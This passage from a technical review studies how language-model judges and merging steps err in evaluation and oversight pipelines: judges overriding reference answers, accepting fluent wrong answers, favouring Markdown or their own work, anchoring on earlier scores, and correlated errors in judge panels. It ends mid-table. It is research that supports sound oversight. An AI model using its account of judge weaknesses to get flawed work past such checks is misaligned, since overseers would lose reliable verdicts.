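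### How a wrong merge hides a disagreement

Suppose five agents each report what a trial protocol requires. Three write that staff should withhold the study drug from participants with chest tightness, and two write that staff should administer it. If the pipeline first groups reports with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and the two instructions score 0.96, all five reports fall into one group. The vote is then recorded as five to none, so a rule that escalates split votes is not triggered.

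If merging gives two conflicting texts the same form, no later check that works only from that form can recover the disagreement. Let c be the merging step and g any later check. If c(x) = c(y), then g(c(x)) = g(c(y)), whether g is a string comparison, an LLM judge or a vote among a hundred agents. The original texts still contain the disagreement, but the pipeline no longer uses them.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* uses a table of synonyms to map diagnoses by doctors and language models to codes before combining them. If the table gave two different diseases the same code, diagnoses of those diseases would count as agreement. Frias measured a related effect in LangChain's redundancy filter, which is supposed to remove repeated documents. At its default threshold, the filter dropped one of two conflicting documents in 20% to 90% of cases, so a later reader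 would not see the conflict.

In a vote, a wrong split is easier to notice than a wrong merge, because it looks like disagreement and someone may investigate. In sanctions screening, a wrong split is harder to notice, because when the first step fails to match a customer with a listed person, it raises no alert and nobody reviews the case. In Huyut's test, spelling comparison and embeddings together missed 5.1% of the listed customers at this step, while the language models that reviewed the alerts missed about 2% of the people they were shown.

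One merge can also cause others. When analysts at OpenSanctions merge two records of a person, the software automatically merges the linked records of the political offices that person held. Smith and colleagues report that these automatic merges produced a third of the pairs in their collection. Later evidence corrects only some mistakes. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) describes a system that neutralized about 12% of the early false matches in a collection of film data by comparing each match with the surrounding records.

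A pipeline can limit the damage by keeping the original texts. *H-Mem* (2026), a memory system for agents, merges names by fuzzy string matching but links each merged entry to the passages it came from, so a later step can check those passages before the agent answers. *MELD* (2026), a method for combining the memories of several agents, keeps every claim it merges and can undo a merge by adding a correction. In tests, it wrongly merged 1.3% of distinct claims and missed none of eight contradictions, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be as high as 31%. It cannot detect a silent error by itself, and *MELD* leaves systematic rechecking of past merges to future work.

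## How do language-model judges err when they decide what an output means?

An LLM judge can avoid many of the errors that embeddings and synonym tables make. *MAGMA* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on memory for agents, compares a judge with a word-overlap score on seven short answers. The answer "not compatible with Mac" got an overlap score of 0.857 out of 1 against the reference "compatible with Mac", but the judge gave it 0. The answer "2 PM" got an overlap score of 0 against the reference "14:00", but the judge gave it 1. Jiang and colleagues picked the cases to show this contrast, so the results do not show how often a judge is right.

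How a language-model judge errs depends largely on how much it has to supply on its own. A judge given a short reference answer only has to recognize a match, while a judge without one has to recall the answer or work it out. If it grades by a rubric or picks the better of two responses, it also has to decide what counts as good.

### Matching a short answer to a reference

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested judges with and without a reference answer. A small model answered the hardest problems in the MATH collection, and other models judged its answers. Chandak and colleagues measured how well these verdicts agreed with those of Math-Verify using Scott's π, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

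| Judge | Reference answer? | Scott's π |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | Yes | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | Yes | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 | No | 0.72 |

About half of the answers were correct, so a π of 0.98 means roughly one disagreement in 100 verdicts, and 0.72 means roughly one in seven. The small model with a reference did far better than a model almost 400 times its size without one. However, the test used Math-Verify, a strict check, as its standard, so it counted a judge as agreeing when both rejected the same correct answer.

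People graded 800 ordinary-language responses to exam questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The larger judges, given the reference answer, agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other, and a 4-billion-parameter model came close. Chandak and colleagues note that this level of agreement is recent and that models from 2023 did the task poorly.

They kept only questions that had a single correct answer and made sense without the multiple-choice options, which removed more than half. Matching is less suitable when many answers are right. If a task asks for any network that contains a loop, a judge that compares the output with one stored network may reject other valid networks. A simple program can check for the loop directly.

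In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested more judges on 2,000 responses, half of them correct and each labelled by at least two people. They also built a hard set of 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two.

| Judge | Standard set | Standard set, no reference | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 77.3% | 62.4% |
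| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% | 51.5% |

The best judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored 95.9% on the standard set and 87.9% on the hard one. Math-Verify scored 67.0% on the standard set, partly because it did little better than chance on the half of the answers that were multiple-choice letters or ordinary text.

The hard-set scores make some judges look worse than they are and others look better. When five judges split three to two, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such cases must be between 40% and 60%. The five judges that Yan and colleagues used to select the set include the first three in the table, so low scores for those three follow from how the set was built. A program that rejected every response would score 70.9%, because 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, and GPT-4o scored 1.7 points higher,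 at 72.6%.

Some of the judges' errors resemble those of strict checks. GPT-4o correctly judged 94.8% of numerical answers overall, but 87.1% of answers with several numbers and 78.1% of equations. Yan and colleagues found that judges often reject an answer because its values are in a different order from the reference or an expression is not simplified.

A developer can also train a model specifically to compare answers. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark with the same name, tested several such models on 3,989 university-level problems in mathematics and science. xVerify-9B-C was right 91.0% of the time, compared with 83.5% for the general model Qwen2.5-7B. But training also made it much less tolerant of answers in unusual forms. In mathematics it accepted only 54% of the correct responses, while the general model accepted 92%.

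### Why judges tend to accept

Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Check | False acceptances | False rejections | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |

The rules were better in both respects here. Aggarwal and colleagues found the reverse when Math-Verify and the o3 judge disagreed about graduate-level formulas. Competition answers are mostly short numbers and expressions, which suit rules.

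Judges' tendency to accept wrong answers is clearest when they have no reference answer. In the human-graded tests by Chandak and colleagues, more than 80% of the errors by strong judges without a reference were false acceptances. The mix of answers can account for part of this share, since a judge that sees mostly wrong answers has more chances to accept one. But if half of the answers were wrong, a judge would be more than four times as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a correct one.

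A likely reason is that the judge has to solve the problem itself. If it can't, it can only go by how plausible the answer looks, and capable models write plausible wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without a reference answer that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Chandak and colleagues suggest that judges may also err because chat models tend to agree with whatever a user presents.

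Yan and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more likely to accept wrong answers, because most of the responses on which their judges disagreed turned out to be wrong. This is weaker evidence, because if most of the 1.45 million initial responses were wrong, most of the disputed ones would be wrong too, even if the judges erred equally in both directions.

Some model-based checks err the other way, rejecting correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite tests of AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easy to spot. The judge in the drone missions also erred only by rejecting correct reports. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a check tests and who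 built it, not on whether it uses a model. The results above fit that view, since a judge can reject a correct answer because it looks different from the reference, or accept a wrong one because it is fluent and there is nothing to compare it to. Some judges even accept empty or irrelevant text, which matters most when another model is trained against them.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

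A judge that is given a reference answer may not use it. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a study of how models handle ambiguous questions, reports a manual review of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash that found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the response said that the two characters have no names. The reference fitted a different reading of the question, such as who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The judge accepted the response based on its own knowledge, and a reader might well agree with that verdict. One error in 30 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 17%.

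Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this behaviour in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took questions from four public collections and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one, either a random answer of the same kind or a plausible mistake. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, for example, they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. They then gave each judge two responses, one that matched the true answer and one that matched the altered reference. They instructed the judge to grade against the reference, so it should accept the response naming Bing Russell and reject the one naming Shere Khan.

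The table shows how often five of the thirteen judges accepted each response after a random replacement. NQ-Open contains general questions, and SciQ contains school science questions.

| Judge | NQ-Open: matches altered reference (should be 100%) | NQ-Open: contradicts it (should be 0%) | SciQ: matches (should be 100%) | SciQ: contradicts (should be 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 8.3% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
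| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 25.9% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.9% | 35.4% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 98.2% | 16.4% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 7.4% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

On SciQ, GPT-4o had a Youden index of about 0, so its verdicts gave no information about whether a response matched the reference. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had indices of about −0.3 because they accepted the contradicting response more often than the matching one. With the original references, the three judges were between 92% and 99% accurate on the same questions.

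Lee and colleagues conclude that all thirteen judges are vulnerable, but the judges differ widely. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy in any of the tests. Model size did not explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-32B lost more accuracy on NQ-Open than the 7-billion-parameter version. Training to reason may explain some of it, since the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B accepted 50.6% of the matching responses on NQ-Open, while the reasoning version accepted 98.2%.

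Several results suggest that the judge's own beliefs cause the loss of accuracy. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own wrong answer as the altered reference, the loss almost disappeared, so the judges could evidently follow the instructions. The loss was larger when the altered reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly. Plausible replacements also reduced accuracy less than random ones did. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o accepted 71.2% of matching responses on NQ-Open.

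This suggests that an oversight pipeline is more at risk when the reference can conflict with what the judge learned in training. No model has learned how much a shop refunded to a particular customer, so a judge has little basis for rejecting a reference of 1200 dollars. Conflicts are more likely when a judge checks answers about public facts or checks against a company policy that differs from common practice.

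Overriding the reference can also help, because stored references are sometimes wrong. But a verdict alone does not show whether the judge relied on the reference or on its own knowledge. A developer could still use the judge's knowledge by asking it to grade against the reference and report any doubts about the reference separately.

Lee and colleagues tried to correct GPT-4o by changing its prompt. The table shows how far accuracy fell on NQ-Open, in percentage points, when an altered reference replaced the original.

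| Prompt | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| Explicit order to use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 |
| Worked examples with altered references | 33.3 | 15.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 8.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of several attempts | 42.7 | 7.1 |

The explicit instruction helped most with random replacements but left more than half of the loss unrecovered. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible replacements but hurt with random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had explicitly disregarded the reference. In the Jungle Book example, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan.

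### Position, length and style

When developers have no reference answer, they often ask a judge which of two responses is better. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured several biases by giving five judges pairs of responses that deserved a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the response with a given feature, minus the share in which it chose the other response. For example, a judge that chose the response with the feature in 40 of 50 pairs, the other response in 2 and a tie in 8 would score (40 − 2)/50 = 0.76.

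| Judge | Prefers longer response | Prefers Markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Markdown is a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. Each style pair presented the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, and Soumik included pairs in both orders so that position could not explain the result. A preference for Markdown might be reasonable if people found it easier to read, but on 30 of the pairs, four of the five judges chose the Markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people.

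In the length pairs, the longer response was about 2.8 times as long but added nothing of value. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. To check that the judges were not judging by length alone, Soumik also cut the ends off some complete responses. Each of the five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of these pairs, although there were only 25 pairs.

Position bias used to be the best-known problem with comparisons. Soumik tested for it with two identical responses and found a bias score of at most 0.04 for every judge. This test is easy because a judge can see that the texts are the same and call a tie, so order may still matter when the responses differ. Soumik cites another benchmark, JudgeSense, in which eight of nine judges tended to answer "A" however the prompt was worded.

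Soumik then tested remedies on 400 pairs of chatbot responses from MT-Bench, each with a recorded human preference. The most successful remedy asks the judge to reason step by step and score five criteria, then repeats the request with the responses in the opposite order. If the two verdicts differ, it records a tie. This raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, to 69.5%, and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 71.0%. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fifteenth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.

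These gains are in overall agreement, so they do not show how much of the preference for Markdown remained. A pipeline could address that bias more directly by using a fixed rule to strip the formatting before the judge reads the responses.

### Does a judge prefer its own work?

Many studies have found that language-model judges rate their own responses above those of other models. A strong model may do so because its responses are better, and researchers disagree about how much bias remains after accounting for quality.

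In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often each judge chose its own response over one of equal quality, then subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons that did not involve the judge's own work. Two other models scored 2,000 responses from 20 models on a scale from 0 to 10, and two responses counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more so. When the judge compared the responses on separate dimensions instead of giving one overall verdict, the bias fell by 31.5% on average.

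The definition of equal quality is weak because the two scoring models disagreed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point gap that counts as a tie. Some of the "equal" pairs must therefore differ in quality, and a judge that correctly preferred its own response in such a pair would look biased. However, Yang and colleagues' labels agreed with those of three human experts 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

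*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached a different result by removing the text. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, thirty times, and then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than those of other models, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. But nearly all the judges liked Kimi's selections. After a correction for the quality of the selections and each judge's severity, the models' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points.

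That figure excludes two judges that gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores. With them included, a preference of 0.18 points remained. Another analysis of all ten judges, which let the effect vary by judge, found no significant average preference but large differences between judges.

Chae and colleagues see their result as support for the view that self-preference is mostly measurement error. They cite work by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes about 90% of it to judges' difficulty in telling good responses from bad ones. But the experiment by Chae and colleagues cannot settle the question, because judges could be neutral about their own choices and still favour their own style. One proposed cause of self-preference is that models favour familiar wording. The experiment used lists of story elements written by someone else, which contain no such wording, while Yang and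 colleagues used ordinary prose, which does.

Chae and colleagues did find that labels clearly affected judges' scores. They told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, and sometimes the label was false. Judges gave an average of 4.9 points to selections labeled as their own and 4.5 to those labeled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges showed the effect. A developer can avoid it by leaving the author's name out of the prompt.

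### Earlier scores

Many pipelines send a rejected output back to the agent for revision and then judge it again. If the judge can see the earlier score, that score may influence the new one, an effect called anchoring.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing mark. In one version of the prompt, the judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, the judge was also told that the text was a revision and that an earlier version had received a certain score. The researchers drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text.

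| Judge | Change in score | Change in acceptance rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | no clear change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no clear change | no clear change |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when shown an earlier score. The effect was weak for code review and stronger for summaries, creative writing and factual questions. In a closer look at a few models, the presence of an earlier score mattered much more than its value, possibly because the judges took it mainly as a sign that the text had failed before. All the earlier scores were below the passing mark, so the experiment does not show whether a high score would raise the next one.

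Anchoring also affects verdicts that are not numbers. On a company's human-labelled classification data, seeing a wrong label led the judge to change 10.18% of its correct verdicts to that label and blocked 48% of error corrections. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the earlier score reduced the overall effect on ratings, though the instruction improved accuracy on the company data. The surest remedy is to keep earlier verdicts out of the judge's prompt.

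### Which biases can reach an equivalence verdict?

A judge that compares one output with a reference is not choosing between two candidates, so only some of these biases apply to it.

| Bias | Relevance when the judge decides whether an output matches a reference |
|---|---|
| Position | Arises only when the judge compares two outputs |
| Length and style | Researchers measured them in comparisons; they could matter if the judge reads a whole response, but hardly if it reads a short extracted answer |
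| Self-preference | Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of it in answer matching |
| Anchoring | Applies to single outputs and can change a category as well as a score |
| Belief in a different answer | Applies directly, as the altered references show |

Position bias could affect a judge that decides whether two agents gave the same answer, because nothing guarantees the same verdict when the answers are swapped. A developer can test for this by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time.

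### Different prompts and repeated runs

A judge's error rate depends on its prompt as well as its model. In the experiment with altered references, GPT-4o lost 48.7 points of accuracy on SciQ with the standard prompt and random replacements. It lost 74.3 points with a prompt from an earlier study, and 34.1 with a prompt that explicitly told it to use the reference. A developer who writes a new prompt therefore can't assume that a published error rate still applies.

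Technical settings can matter even more. Li and colleagues limited the judge's output to eight tokens (words or word fragments) in one test. Models that write out their reasoning first, such as those in the Qwen3 family, never reached a verdict, so their coverage was zero. In the anchoring study, 3.5% of 192,000 requests produced no usable score, with the failures concentrated in the smaller models. For Llama-3.2-3B, 27.4% of the planned sets of three ratings were incomplete.

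Changing the judge can shift a rubric score more than changing the output. In the study by Chae and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 gave other models' selections an average of 3.5 points out of 7, while Mistral Large 3 gave largely the same selections 6.0. If the passing mark were 5, Claude would probably reject most of them and Mistral would probably accept most. Developers therefore have to reset the passing mark when they replace or update the judge.

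Random sampling can also change a judge's verdict between runs of the same prompt. The temperature setting controls the amount of randomness, and zero turns it off. Averaging many runs or lowering the temperature reduces this variation but not a bias present in every run. Kapetanovic and colleagues repeated each request 100 times at each of four temperatures, and the average effect of the earlier score was −0.27 points at temperature zero and −0.26 at the highest. Taking a majority vote over several attempts also did not stop GPT-4o from overriding a reference.

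## Can several judges or statistical correction make up for judge errors?

Running a judge repeatedly does not remove its bias, so developers combine verdicts from several models, or pay people to label a sample of outputs and use those labels to correct the judge's average score.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority vote is right more often than any single juror if an odd number of jurors err independently and each has the same probability p, above 1/2, of being right. The majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. With p = 0.7, three jurors reach p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, and nine reach 0.901. If p is below 1/2, adding jurors makes the majority less accurate.

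Judges' errors are independent if one judge's mistake on a case gives no information about whether another judge will make one. Nine identical copies of a judge all make the same mistakes, so if each copy is right 70% of the time, their majority is too. Models from different companies make partly correlated errors.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on textual inference. The judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, each with labels from 100 people, and counted the most common label as correct.

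For each of the 36 pairs of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, scoring an error as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. The average correlation was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics turns this figure into an effective number of judges. If the errors of k judges each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

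n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, here 2.56, so even a thousand judges this correlated would be worth fewer than three independent ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three inference collections as Kohli and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would be if the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently.

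| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI, also textual inference | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI, choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench, choosing the better response | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel led on MNLI by two items in 1,000, and Kohli's program had to break 11 ties arbitrarily. On the other tasks, the best single judge did better than the panel.

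Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it appears. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of them, or about one in eleven. If the judges' errors had been independent, about one in 5,000 unanimous labels would have been wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

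### How far do contested labels limit the result?

Many of these items have no clearly correct answer, and Kohli drew a third of them from the items people disagreed on most. All nine judges missed the majority label on 51 items. Of these, 36 came from the most contested third, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer. If several models favour the same defensible minority reading, this method counts that as a shared error.

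Contested items make people's errors correlate too. Kohli estimated that ten human labels on MNLI are worth 5.8 effective votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08, far below the 0.39 for models. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine model judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. The result was similar on RewardBench, where the answers are less disputed, although all nine judges leaned towards the response labelled "A", which may have added some shared errors.

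Disputed labels therefore probably explain only part of the correlation. But the two-vote figure comes from classification and preference tasks. Kohli did not test judges that compare a short answer with a reference, and those judges' errors could be more or less correlated.

### Why other studies find that panels help

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) combined three small models and compared their verdicts with people's on three sets of questions. The table gives the agreement as Cohen's kappa.

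| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every set and cost less than a seventh as much. It narrowly beat its own best member on two sets and lost to it on one. The prompt also accounted for much of GPT-4's weak result on Natural Questions, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

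These results are compatible with Kohli's. Kohli's nine judges were right on 67.5% of the MNLI items on average, so the panel beat its average member by 4.5 points but only matched the best one. A developer needs human labels to identify the best judge, which varies by task (Qwen3-32B on MNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI). Without labels, a developer can use a panel to reduce the risk of relying on a poor judge.

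The effective number of judges is also a poor indicator of accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
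| Six frontier models and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Although the three strongest models shared most of their errors, they made few. Hossain and colleagues counted tied votes as wrong, which somewhat understates the accuracy of the small models' panel, where 13% of votes were tied.

Two panels with the same average accuracy and error correlation can gain differently from extra judges. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on combining unreliable solvers, shows that the gain from adding more and more judges depends on how often an item pushes the whole group's accuracy below 50%, because the majority always gets such items wrong once the panel is large enough. In both of these invented cases, a single judge is right 75% of the time and the error correlation is 0.12.

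| Each judge's chance of being right | One judge | Nine judges | Very many judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on nine-tenths of items, 30% on the rest | 75% | 89% | 90% |
| 60% on half of the items, 90% on the other half | 75% | 87% | 100% |

Few items in Amazon's product catalogue seem to mislead every judge. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models, with three prompts each, whether a product description supports a stated value such as "colour: silver". The errors of these 21 judges had a correlation of 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Still, the majority vote agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better. An expert audited 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none, so the true error rate of unanimous verdicts is probably below 3%.

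However, that comparison favours the panel. The panel agreed with the data-generating program's label on 89% of the products, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted those labels without human review, so any judge that disagreed with them was counted as wrong. Experts decided the correct label for the other 1,416 products and agreed with the panel on 786 of them (56%). After adjusting for the errors that the audit found among the accepted labels, the panel's accuracy is about 93%.

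### Better ways to combine verdicts

A majority vote gives every judge the same weight. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using Dawid–Skene, a standard method from 1979 that infers each judge's error rates from how the judges agree and disagree. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent panel. Weights based on the correlations between judges' errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

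Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had more success with a method that looks for the causes of shared errors. They model each score as a mixture of the output's true quality and hidden influences, such as length, that affect many judges. They use the correlations among the scores to separate links between individual judges from a few factors common to many. They then assume the strongest common factor is quality and weight the judges accordingly, without human labels.

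With 11 to 20 small judges, one version of CARE had the lowest error on all six scoring tasks. Its largest gain was on UltraFeedback, where it cut error by 26.8% relative to majority voting but only 9% relative to a plain average. The better of two versions ranked first on five of six classification and preference tasks. The choice of version matters, because on one of these tasks one version scored 54% and the other 70%, while majority voting scored 63%.

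Kohli expects such methods to face the same limit but did not test CARE. The two sets of results do not conflict, because Zhao and colleagues mainly compare ways of combining the same small judges, and a better combination can still fall short of one excellent judge. CARE's central assumption fails if all the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, and the method then mistakes length for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest a small set of human ratings as a safeguard.

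Panels more reliably cancel out differences in strictness between judges. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) ranked five models on MT-Bench with five judges. When one randomly chosen judge did all the scoring, the top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of repeated samples. Rotating the judges through the tasks cut this to 20% with the same number of judge calls. A bias shared by all five judges would remain, because the full panel's ranking was the standard for comparison.

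Correlated errors also affect significance tests that compare two systems. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs of responses, a test that treats the 1,000 votes as independent overstates the evidence. Hossain and colleagues report that, in repeated samples from one part of RewardBench, such a test showed a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

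### Correcting an average with known error rates

If a developer knows how often a judge errs in each direction, simple algebra can correct its average. Let t be the true share of correct outputs, a the false-acceptance rate and r the false-rejection rate. The judge accepts a share 1 − r of the correct outputs and a share a of the wrong ones:

observed acceptance rate = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a = a + t(1 − a − r) = a + J × t

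Solving for t gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-acceptance rate) / J

Cai and colleagues' language-model verifier, for example, had a = 0.336 and J = 0.502. If it accepts 60% of a new model's answers, the estimated true rate is (0.60 − 0.336)/0.502, or about 53%. If it accepts 30%, the estimate is negative, which indicates sampling error or error rates that no longer apply.

The correction fixes the average but doesn't change any individual verdict. In the example, about 27% of the accepted answers are still wrong, and the formula can't identify which ones. It can therefore make a benchmark score more accurate, but it can't be used to decide whether a pipeline should release a particular refund.

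Dividing by J also magnifies uncertainty. Suppose people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to estimate the judge's two error rates. The corrected rate then has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, even if the judge grades a million new answers. If people instead labelled 200 random answers from the new model and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7 points. The formula saves work only if the developer can reuse the same error rates for many models.

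### When the error rates change

Reusing a judge's error rates for a different model is risky because the rates depend on the model being judged. The verifier in Gupta and Joshi caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but 17% of a stronger model's. If, for illustration, it rejects 10% of correct answers from either model and the stronger model is right half the time, it accepts 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.83 = 86.5% of the stronger model's answers. Correcting this with the weak model's error rates gives (0.865 − 0.32)/0.58 = 94%, further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 86.5%.

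Changing error rates can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. Each extra correct answer is marked wrong because it differs from the key, so A scores 95 and B, the better model, scores 85. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always occurs on yes-or-no questions if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does.

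One partial remedy is to estimate error rates separately for different kinds of output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them vary between groups. A developer could group outputs by language or answer format, but would have to know which groups matter and get information about the judge's errors in each.

A safer method is to have people label a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of 10,000 refund reports. People label a random 200 of them and accept 54%, while the judge accepts 62% of the same 200. The judge was 8 points too lenient on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 8 = 52%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are. With the best weighting of the judge's verdicts, it is also at least as precise as using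 the human labels alone.

### Why a weak judge saves at most half of the labels

Dorner and colleagues show that the number of human labels a judge can replace depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. At best, n human labels combined with unlimited judge verdicts are equivalent to n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone.

They then prove that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The result applies to any unbiased estimate based on yes-or-no scores and random sampling.

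This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it judges. For example, if 90 of a model's 100 outputs are correct and the judge assesses 90 of the 100 correctly, the judge's ten mistakes can be distributed among the outputs in different ways.

| Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | 100 human labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 labels |
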